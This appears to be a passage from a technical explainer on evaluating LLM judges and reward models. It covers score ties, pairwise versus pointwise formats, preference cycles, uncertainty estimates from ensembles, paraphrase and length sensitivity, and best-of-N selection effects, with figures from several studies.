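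### A judge that tied two-thirds of its pairs

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how many ties scoring produces, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four responses from similar sources. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of them, one under different instructions, and a larger Llama model wrote the fourth.

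GPT-5 scored each response with a whole number from 0 to 100 and gave no explanation. It used only about 20 of the 101 possible values, and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The reference scores, which Landesberg took from an existing dataset, were tied in 16.1% of pairs. When GPT-5 scored the two responses differently, its ranking matched the reference ranking 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as a coin flip lowers that to 55.2%.

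Correlating scores across all responses, a common check on judges, would have made these scores look better than they were. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 on this check, largely because both sets of scores were low on the same prompts. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27, and this is the relevant figure for preference pairs, which compare two responses to the same prompt.

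Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly.

| Format | Ties | Right when it picked a winner | Right overall, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

The judge had given both responses the same score in roughly 4,190 of these pairs. The reference scores were also tied in only about one in eight of them. In the other 3,662, direct comparison picked the response with the higher reference score 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% for pairs with a small gap between reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with a large gap.

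The judge's direct verdicts on these tied responses were right more often than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it could detect many differences that its scores didn't record, including some large ones. The scoring format caused those ties.

The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response. Even if all 500 were among the 3,662 and the judge got every one right, its accuracy on the rest would still be 75%. The comparison prompt also allowed a tie only if the responses were "truly indistinguishable". That partly explains the low tie rate, but it wouldn't by itself make the judge's choices accurate. A more serious limit is that the reference scores are only proxies for quality. If they share a bias with GPT-5, some of the agreement may come from that bias.

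### Few values in use

Landesberg also tested whether coarse rounding explains the ties. On 3,741 prompts, forcing GPT-5's scores into 20 bins left the tie rate at 65% and didn't change how well the judge picked the best of four responses. Landesberg concludes that rounding doesn't fully explain the ties, but the judge was already using only about 20 values, so the extra rounding could remove almost no distinctions between scores.

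A simulation in the same paper is more informative because it kept the judge's underlying error fixed while varying the number of available scores. On a scale where random selection is 0% and perfect selection is 100%, the simulated judge reached 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 values and 40.8% with five. Having only 20 values therefore reduces performance only slightly by itself.

GPT-5's scores produced so many ties because they clustered on very few values for any one prompt. A judge would tie about as often if it gave one score to 79% of the responses to each prompt and a second score to the other 21%. Adding points to the scale reduces ties only if the judge uses them.

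Other judges also gave tied scores, but at different rates. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 tied 24.8% of pairs, while four others, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tied 55% to 61%.

Direct comparison didn't always do better than scoring, either. When GPT-4.1-mini picked the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts, scoring them achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, and comparing all six pairs achieved 12.3%. In a 40-prompt test, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing. But GPT-5's scores achieved only 21.0% in the main study, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The small test probably differed in some other way, so it is weak evidence against comparing.

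### Winners between equal responses

Most of the pairs that GPT-5 scored as ties had a difference that direct comparison could detect. When a pair has no such difference, a judge asked to compare the responses may pick a winner anyway. Yagubyan raised this concern about two OpenAI judges that picked winners in direct comparisons, even though their scores for the responses differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale.

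In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with responses of known equal quality. They wrote 400 requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs. Both responses in each pair obeyed every rule, but a model had rewritten one of them to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. The instructions told the judges to consider only the formatting rules, so the right verdict was always a tie. When four Llama and Qwen judges scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When the judges compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

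The researchers also recorded the judges' preferences on MT-Bench pairs, then rewrote the losing response in the same three ways without changing its facts. The preference switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time in direct comparisons and 9% of the time when the judges gave scores.

Some of that stability could be insensitivity, because a small change in how the judge sees a response may not change its score. Another of their experiments suggests that insensitivity isn't the whole explanation. When a response broke one or two formatting rules but sounded assertive, direct comparison became much less accurate at identifying the response that obeyed them all. Scoring remained about as accurate as it had been without the assertive tone, so it was still sensitive to a difference that mattered.

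Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that comparing responses strengthens a judge's preference for wordiness and an authoritative tone. To counter this, they had the judge analyse each response separately before comparing them. This improved the judge's results on LLMBar, where the worse response is superficially appealing, and beat separate scoring on MT-Bench.

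These findings are consistent with Landesberg's because the tied pairs were different. Direct comparison helps when tied responses differ in something that matters, and hurts when they differ only in tone or length. A developer can find out which kind of tie is more common by checking the judge's direct verdicts on a sample of tied pairs against an expert or a program. If the verdicts are right only about half the time, keeping the ties is better.

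The better format also depends on the judge. In experiments on judges' probabilities, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy on RewardBench by comparing responses and 88.0% by scoring them separately, using the best settings for each format. Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.2% by comparing and 79.3% by scoring.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, use the term score-comparison inconsistency for a conflict between a judge's scores for two responses and its direct verdict on them. Their definition covers two cases:

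- One response has the higher score, but the direct comparison favours the other response or ends in a tie.
- The scores are equal, but the direct comparison picks a winner.

By this definition, the poems at 7.4 and 6.6 are an inconsistent pair if the judge scores both 7 but then correctly prefers the first. On about 10,800 pairs scored from 1 to 5, the inconsistency rate was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B.

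The rate alone doesn't show how many of these conflicts are reversals. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) breaks down such conflicts for an older judge, GPT-3.5, and for human annotators. Both rated responses from 1 to 7 and also compared them directly, with a tie allowed.

| Result | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs | People, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 42% | 41% |
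| One format ties, the other picks a winner | 49% | 45% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 9% | 14% |

Most of the disagreements in the paper's headline figure, nearly 60% of pairs, are therefore cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners were different 38% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 34% of the time for people. The inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality than the consistent ones.

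The feedback format also affected the reward models trained on it. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, used each to pick the best of 64 responses, and measured how much this improved a language model's win rate against a reference model. When people compared the responses, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, so the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared. A developer who evaluates a model in the same format that produced its training labels may therefore overestimate the benefit of that format.

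### Preference cycles

Direct comparisons can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer poem A to poem B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences form a cycle and are called non-transitive. Scoring responses separately can't produce a cycle if each response keeps one score, because the scores rank all the responses.

A Bradley-Terry reward model can't reproduce a cycle either, since it gives each response a single number. If it trains on one label for each of the three pairs, its loss is lowest when all three poems get the same reward.

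Ordinary errors are enough to create cycles. If a judge guesses on all three pairs of responses A, B and C, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts form a cycle, or 25%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate is 13% if A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, and 3% if those gaps are 2. A judge that gives the same verdicts on every run can still produce cycles, because it can make a different mistake on each pair.

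*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that cycles become more common as the compared models get closer in overall performance. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses to the AlpacaEval prompts from sets of three models, judging each pair in both orders. Its preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in performance and on 8.5% when all three were close. The same trend appeared when the test was extended to 20 models.

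With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% however close the models were. Guessing would give about 25%, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this judge couldn't tell the responses apart.

Position bias caused some of the cycles. They were more common on prompts where the order of the responses affected a verdict, and averaging over both orders made GPT-4-Turbo's cycles less frequent. But some cycles remained where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may produce these by applying different criteria to different pairs. Independent errors on close pairs would produce much the same pattern, so the cycles alone don't establish this explanation.

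Letting the judge declare ties made non-transitive preferences more common. This may seem odd, but ties create contradictions of their own. *TrustJudge* counts two kinds of violation:

- The judge prefers A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C.
- The judge ties A with B and B with C, but picks a winner between A and C.

The second kind caused most of the violations, and it can occur without any error. Suppose three poems have qualities of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6, and the judge can't detect differences smaller than 0.5. It will tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but correctly prefer the third to the first. The *TrustJudge* baseline also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changed the verdict, so position bias added to the count.

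Reported cycle rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts the share of responses that belong to any cycle, including cycles that contain ties.

| Source | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts on which three responses violate transitivity | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Samples where A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C | 7.6% |
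| *TrustJudge* | GPT-4o | Sets of four responses with any violation | 11.7% |
| *TrustJudge* | GPT-4o | Sets of five responses with any violation | 24.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses caught up in a cycle | 68.0% |

The two GPT-4o rates differ mainly because a set of four responses contains four groups of three, while a set of five contains ten. If each group of three independently had about a 3% chance of a violation, the rates would be roughly 12% and 27%.

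Yu and colleagues also tested whether removing contradictory labels produces a better judge. They trained small judges on Qwen2.5-Max's comparisons, with and without the roughly 20% that caused cycles. Filtering lowered the trained judge's rate of cycles from 64.3% to 50.5%, but raised its agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points.

### Averaging the judge's score distribution

The probabilities that reveal a near tie between two verdicts can also separate responses with the same score. Instead of recording only the most likely score, the developer averages over every possible one:

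average score = sum of (score × its probability).

The table applies this to the poems from the start of this section, plus a third one.

| | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Chance of 8 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couplets | 0% | 60% | 40% | 7 | 7.4 |
| Looser poem | 40% | 60% | 0% | 7 | 6.6 |
| Third poem | 0% | 40% | 60% | 8 | 7.6 |

The couplets and the looser poem have the same most likely score, but their average scores differ by 0.8. The gap between the couplets and the third poem is one point using the most likely scores, but 0.2 using the averages.

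Wang and colleagues had LLM judges score RewardBench responses from 1 to 9 without an explanation. Averaging over a judge's possible scores, instead of taking the most likely one, raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the average picked the right winner in 72% of those. Since a tie earned half a point, breaking them added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. The same calculation for Llama, with 35% ties and 69% accuracy on them, gives 6.7 points.

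A finer scale reduced ties less reliably. With 99 points instead of nine, Llama's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%.

*TrustJudge* combines averaging with a 100-point scale. For GPT-4o, averaging alone lowered score-comparison inconsistency from 28.0% to 25.5%, the finer scale alone lowered it to 24.0%, and the two together lowered it to 22.6%, so most of the conflicts remained. The new scores were more consistent but not clearly more accurate. On the original 5-point scale, they were closer to the reference than the old scores in only 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge.

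*TrustJudge* applies the same approach to direct comparisons. It adds up each verdict's probability over both orders and takes the verdict with the highest total, instead of recording a tie when the orders disagree. GPT-4o's violations in sets of five fell from 24.3% to 6.0%, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. But a tie counted as wrong whenever the reference had a winner, so breaking ties at random could also have raised the accuracy.

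When a judge's probabilities aren't available, a developer can sample several scores and average them. Landesberg did this with five scores per response on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The 99% is hard to reconcile with the main study, where a third of pairs had different scores. For both figures to hold, when one of a prompt's four responses scored differently from the other three, it would almost always have to score lower.

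Breaking ties can make labels worse. When Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores using response length, the judges got better at picking the best response, by 2.6 percentage points on the scale from random to perfect selection. But their accuracy on pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points, because the adjustment separated tied responses in ways that didn't match their quality.

Averaging also brings back the risk of picking a winner between two equally good responses, because their averages will rarely be exactly the same. Tripathi and colleagues describe using averages too, but 85% to 93% of the pairs in their experiment had identical scores, which suggests that they counted ties on whole numbers. *TrustJudge* lets developers set a tolerance and treat any smaller difference as a tie, and its results were better with a small tolerance than with none. A tolerance treats equal gaps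 the same way anywhere on the scale, which rounding does not.

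## Uncertainty in reward-model scores

A reward model scores each response separately, like a pointwise LLM judge, but its scores are long decimals instead of points on a short scale. Two different responses therefore almost never tie, so even close pairs get a winner. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. Across those models, the two replies about an outdoor running routine discussed earlier had an average margin of 0.0027 and a standard deviation of 0.22, about 80 times the average. If the margins follow a normal curve, a developer who trained only one such model would have a 50.5% chance of getting one that scores the first reply higher and a 49.5% chance of getting the opposite ranking.

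### Only differences within a prompt count

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter, so a reward model's scores can include a constant that varies by prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) writes this constant as C(x), where x is the prompt. A goldfish poem that scores 7 for one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a soup recipe that scores 5 for another.

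Comparing responses to different prompts requires training data other than preference pairs. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on four levels of user satisfaction, which a language model inferred from users' next messages. Its scores, which run from 1 to 4, separated replies that users accepted from those they rejected, across different prompts, better than the scores of models trained on pairs. The test data came from the same pipeline as the training data, which gave WildReward an advantage. Preference pairs don't require comparison across prompts, because both responses answer the same prompt and any constant added to that prompt's scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

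### A tie requires a threshold

A reward model can label a pair as a tie only if the developer sets a threshold and treats any smaller score difference as a tie. No single threshold works for every model, since a difference of 0.2 may be large on one model's scale and small on another's.

Developers have often chosen such numbers by hand. When training reward models for Llama 2, Meta tried required margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for labels ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn the thresholds from graded labels. They use the same model that Agresti fitted to the typewriter ribbons, except that a reward model computes the gap between the two responses.

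The trained models predicted about 85% of held-out labels to within one grade. This test is lenient for close pairs, because predicting a tie counts as correct even when the annotator had the mildest preference.

### A gap of 1 with an error of 2

Suppose the couplets are truly better than the looser poem by 1 point, and the margins from retrained reward models are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 2. Zero is then half a standard deviation below the average margin, so 31% of the models would reverse the label. The table shows what happens if the developer records a tie whenever the margin is below a threshold.

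| Threshold | Correct label | Reversed label | Tie | Share of winners that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| 2 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 18% |
| 4 | 7% | 1% | 93% | 9% |

Keeping only pairs whose score margin exceeds a threshold makes the remaining labels more reliable but exaggerates the gap between the responses. With a threshold of 2 and a true gap of 1, the margins behind the correct labels average 3.3.

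An annotator's random error changes from one judgment to the next, so a developer can reduce it by asking again. A reward model's error varies randomly only between training runs. Once trained, the model gives the same text essentially the same score every time, so scoring a pair of responses 100 times would repeat the same mistake. The mistake can also extend to similar pairs. For example, a model that happens to overrate loose rhymes will reverse the labels on many pairs of poems in favor of the looser rhymes, and its error will look like systematic bias in that dataset.

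### Limited data and random labels

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty about a preference, which arises because the reward model has seen too little relevant data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which arises because labels vary even for the same pair of responses.

If 55% of annotators prefer a poem in couplets to another poem, a reward model trained on unlimited labels would learn a score gap of 0.20 between them. Retraining would produce the same gap, so epistemic uncertainty would be zero, but the model still couldn't reliably predict the next annotator's choice. With two answers about an obscure programming language, nearly every expert might prefer the same one, while reward models trained on few such pairs rank the answers differently. More labels would reduce the disagreement between models about the programming answers, but wouldn't make annotators' choices between the poems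 more predictable.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary reward model outputs one score and no estimate of either kind of uncertainty. They add that training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. This is true if the dataset stores majority votes, but a dataset of individual votes preserves the proportions across many similar pairs.

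The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds, data order or training data. The models' margins should be similar unless the training data is insufficient to determine the answer, in which case they should spread out.

A small ensemble of reward models gives a poor estimate of how much their scores vary. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)), where K is the number of models. The formula gives 71% for five models, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. An ensemble of five can therefore be used to tell whether one group of pairs is more uncertain than another, but its variance for any single pair is only a rough estimate.

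### Ten scores for one response

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much ten identically configured reward models differ on RewardBench. Scores were on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance of the preferred response's score and of the margin between the two responses' scores. The last column, calculated from the margin's variance, shows how often a single model would reverse a true gap of 1.

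| Category | Variance of the score | Variance of the margin | Reversed labels at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Chat Hard | 4.53 | 0.24 | 2% |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 | Under 0.1% |

A score variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points on a 20-point scale. Much of that variation affects both responses to a prompt equally, like the constant C(x), and disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin's variance would be about twice the score's variance, or roughly 8 to 10. A developer who assumed independence would expect 36% to 38% of labels to be reversed in each of the four categories.

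A label can also be unreliable when the variance is low. The variance of 0.01 for reasoning corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. If two solutions differ by a single wrong step and the true gap in their scores is 0.05, the chance of a reversal is again 31%.

The ten models also shared almost all their weights. Each was a small output layer, with 2,048 weights, on top of the same 2-billion-parameter model, which Banerjee and colleagues froze before the final stage of training. An error in the shared model would affect all ten scores, so the ensemble probably understates how much fully retrained models would differ. However, nine of the layers were added late and trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may come from their random starting weights.

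### Errors that every member shares

If all the reward models in an ensemble share a bias, their disagreement won't reveal it and a majority vote won't remove it. For example, if they all overrate long responses, the variance of their margins can be low even though the average margin is wrong.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the shared origins of ensemble members matter. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from different random seeds and then turned each copy into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

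When two reward models with similar accuracy but different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant replies. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. But a developer who recorded the top response as "chosen" would often record a different response after switching to the other model.

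Reward-model ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training, and both worked better than a single model. All the ensembles still made some errors. In one ensemble, every model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Language models trained against the ensembles wrote summaries that were too long and assistant replies that overused formulaic layouts.

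These models are small and old by current standards, but an ensemble from October 2026 has a similar limitation. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models, which compare two responses directly, on separate sets of prompts. They then compared the ensemble's average verdict with that of a reference language model. The ensemble matched the reference on 92.0% of pairs in the lowest-variance tenth of the held-out set, but on only 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth.

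High variance across the ensemble is a useful warning sign, but it misses most of the errors. The ensemble was wrong on 24.3% of all pairs and on 40.6% of the tenth of pairs with the highest variance, so that tenth contained only about 17% of the errors. A randomly chosen wrong verdict has higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Variance can also be high because two responses have similar scores, even if the models don't lack data. Formenti and colleagues measured the variance of predicted probabilities, which are most sensitive to changes in log-odds near 50%. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% by 12 points but a probability of 98% by less than 1 point. The same disagreement between models in log-odds therefore produces a higher variance when the two responses have similar scores.

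To separate near ties from more serious mistakes, the researchers had the reference model judge each new pair 11 times, in random order. Among pairs of ordinary responses from a small language model, 4.4% had high variance and a verdict from the ensemble that reversed the reference model's. In more than half of those, or 2.6% of all pairs, the reference model favoured one response by more than 80 to 20, so they weren't near ties. But the ensemble reversed the verdict on 34.3% of all these pairs, so the high-variance tenth contained only about 13% of the reversals, compared with the 10% expected in a randomly chosen tenth.

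### When ten models reject a label

Researchers can also use an ensemble to check existing labels. In the study with the running-routine example, Wang and colleagues calculated how much higher the annotator's chosen response scored than the rejected one in each HH-RLHF pair, averaged across their ten models. They call this average the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means the rejected response scored higher on average even though all ten models had been trained on the opposite label.

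They sorted the validation pairs by preference strength and had GPT-4 label them again.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agreed with the original label |
|---|---|
| Highest preference strength | 95.6% |
| Preference strength near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest preference strength | 16.4% |

The near-zero group seems to consist of close pairs, on which GPT-4 and the annotators agreed little more often than chance. In the lowest group, GPT-4 mostly agreed with the reward models rather than the annotators. This suggests that many of the annotators' labels were mistakes, but GPT-4 and the reward models could also share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Even without a shared bias, a negative margin doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because under the Bradley-Terry model some annotators will prefer the response with the lower reward.

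The spread between the ten models was smallest on pairs with a moderate preference strength and grew towards both extremes. In one pair with a strong preference, a user asked for the singer Demi Lovato's home address, and one response refused while the other offered an address. The average margin was 9.16, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The running replies had a standard deviation of only 0.22, but their average margin was almost zero, so the winner was far less certain. A developer who flagged pairs by spread alone would flag the address pair and miss the near tie. Dividing the average margin by the standard deviation avoids this mistake, giving about 9 for the address pair and 0.01 for the running replies.

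### What a margin predicts

A reward model's margins are well calibrated if the probabilities they imply match the model's actual accuracy. A margin of 1 implies 73% accuracy, for example, so a model that is right on only 60% of such pairs is overconfident. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by their implied probability, find the difference between that probability and the actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences.

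WildReward's calibration error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Peng and colleagues used half of the test pairs to fit a curve that converts each model's margins into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. The result therefore shows how informative the margins are after this correction, but it doesn't establish whether a developer can put raw margins straight into the Bradley-Terry formula.

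When the same team kept only pairs whose WildReward scores differed by more than 0.2, about half of the pairs remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy on all pairs was 77% or 78%, depending on the size of the model, so accuracy on the pairs with smaller margins must have been 67% to 70%, which is much better than guessing.

A reward model that is well calibrated on average can still make large errors on particular kinds of pairs. For example, it may have no overall calibration error if it is overconfident when the longer answer is wrong and underconfident when the shorter answer is right.

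*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty to a reward model:

- An ensemble of small output networks, all reading the same language model's internal representation of the response.
- An ensemble of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the whole language model processes the text.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a single model and repeats the scoring, so that the variation between repeats serves as the uncertainty.
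- A Bayesian output layer, which calculates a range of plausible weights from the training data and converts it into a range for each score.

Each method gives a response a score with an interval around it. A verdict between two responses counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. With a good method, correct verdicts should often be confident and wrong ones rarely.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 pairs. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both the Bayesian layer and the small networks did much better when they started from Skywork's reward models than from general-purpose Qwen models. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence.

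Declaring a tie whenever two scores' intervals overlap can be too cautious. In the chat data from Banerjee and colleagues, the standard deviation was typically about 2 for a score and about 1.2 for the margin between two scores. Intervals extending one standard deviation on either side of each score would overlap until the scores were 4 points apart, even though a margin of 4 is more than three times its own standard deviation. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* reduce this problem with a method from Eisenstein and colleagues, which pushes the sum of each pair's scores towards zero during training so that the constant C(x) can't vary freely between ensemble members.

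### Paraphrases, formats and length

A reward model can also change its preference when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by altering RewardBench pairs in 28 ways. Some changes were small, such as adding spaces around punctuation, while others were designed to mislead. A language model also paraphrased the prompt and both responses. The ranking should have stayed the same, but one of the most accurate reward models on the original benchmark reversed its preference after only a few words changed.

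The researchers then trained a more robust model by penalising it for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

| Category | Standard model, paraphrases | Standard model, other changes | Robust model, paraphrases | Robust model, other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
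| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

These figures understate how many labels changed. If paraphrasing turns 10% of labels from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 5 points even though 15% of labels changed. Some changes may also be legitimate, since a paraphrase can make one response clearer than the other. The robust model was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate than the standard model on the original pairs.

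Formatting can matter even more than wording. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model had evidently learned to associate the box with correct solutions.

Length and style can mislead reward models. Peng and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs test whether a reward model picks the factually correct response despite irrelevant differences in style and length.

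| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy pairs | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 92.2% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 69.7% |

The Skywork model scored 42.1% on the hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so style and length led it to the wrong response more often than the facts led it to the right one. WildReward did better on these pairs, despite being the least accurate of the four models on RewardBench. Peng and colleagues suggest that its training data discouraged it from rewarding length because users complain about long answers that are wrong.

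An ensemble trained on the same pairs could easily miss such errors, because every member can learn the same clue. Scoring several paraphrases of each response would better test sensitivity to wording, but it would not remove a preference for length if the paraphrases were all equally long.

### Equal quality or divided opinion

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry reward model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two responses' scores. Responses that people disagree about can therefore look like responses of equal quality, although the disputed MultiPref pairs didn't even get smaller margins.

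Variance-aware reward models give each response two numbers, an average reward r and a standard deviation s that describes how much people's opinions of it vary. As in Thurstone's law, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ[ (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ],

where Φ gives the area under a normal curve to the left of a point. Unlike in the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the standard deviation can differ between responses.

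Preference labels don't determine both the average reward and the standard deviation. Suppose two poems have average rewards 0.2 apart and standard deviations of 0.7. The better one wins 58% of votes. Two answers to a political question with average rewards 1 point apart and standard deviations of 3.5 would also split 58 to 42, because multiplying every number in the formula by 5 leaves the result unchanged. Labels only compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier. A model trained only on votes could assign the larger numbers to the poems, as if they were contested, and the smaller numbers to the political answers, as if they were nearly equal, and fit the data just as well.

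Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two absolute judgments, called anchors: whether a response passes a low quality bar and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people think a response passes the low bar and 16% think it passes the high one, the bars must lie one standard deviation below and above its average score, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, which means opinions about the response are more divided.

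Two anchors are provably enough to determine both numbers, and the method recovered both in a simulation where the true values were known. It also improved predictions on four real datasets with split votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

But better predictions don't show that the learned standard deviations measure human disagreement. For the real datasets, the anchors came from another reward model's score or from quality ratings that the researchers combined into one score per response. One score is enough to tell whether a response passes each bar, but not what proportion of people would agree, so the model's standard deviation could mostly reflect how hard that score is to predict. Anchors from several people per response would measure disagreement more directly, but few preference datasets contain them.

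### The highest and lowest of many

Developers often use a reward model to score several responses to a prompt, then pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The BEACON project uses 16 responses per prompt, and Peng and colleagues used four or eight. This gives large margins, but the top response probably scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it.

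If quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, half of the average margin between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses comes from error, however many responses the developer scores. The last column of the table covers a different problem, in which one response in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it far too high.

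| Responses scored | Average margin, highest against lowest | Average true gap | Prompts with at least one badly overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 200 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 87% |

If reward-model scores had only the ordinary error, a pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses would get the wrong label about 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pair. However, the margin between the two scores would be about twice as large as it should be.

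Rare, large errors in reward-model scores affect more labels as the number of responses per prompt grows. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being badly overrated, and an overrated response always gets the top score, then one becomes "chosen" for 15% of prompts with 16 responses and for 87% with 200. Scoring more responses gives the developer a better chance of finding an excellent one, but also raises the risk of choosing one that scores well because of a weakness in the reward model.

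Eisenstein and colleagues found that when one reward model was used to pick the best of several responses, it scored its choice higher than other reward models did. Models with the same pretraining gave scores closer to its own, while models with different pretraining scored the choice considerably lower. Some of the score was therefore specific to the model that made the selection, and some was an error that related models shared.

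Selection also favours responses with especially uncertain scores. In a simulation by Banerjee and colleagues, the worst of three responses had the noisiest score and so sometimes looked like the best. A model that learned from the scores alone did worse than random choice in 39% of cases. Accounting for each score's variance reduced that share to almost zero, but the simulation used the exact variances, which can't be obtained from a small ensemble.

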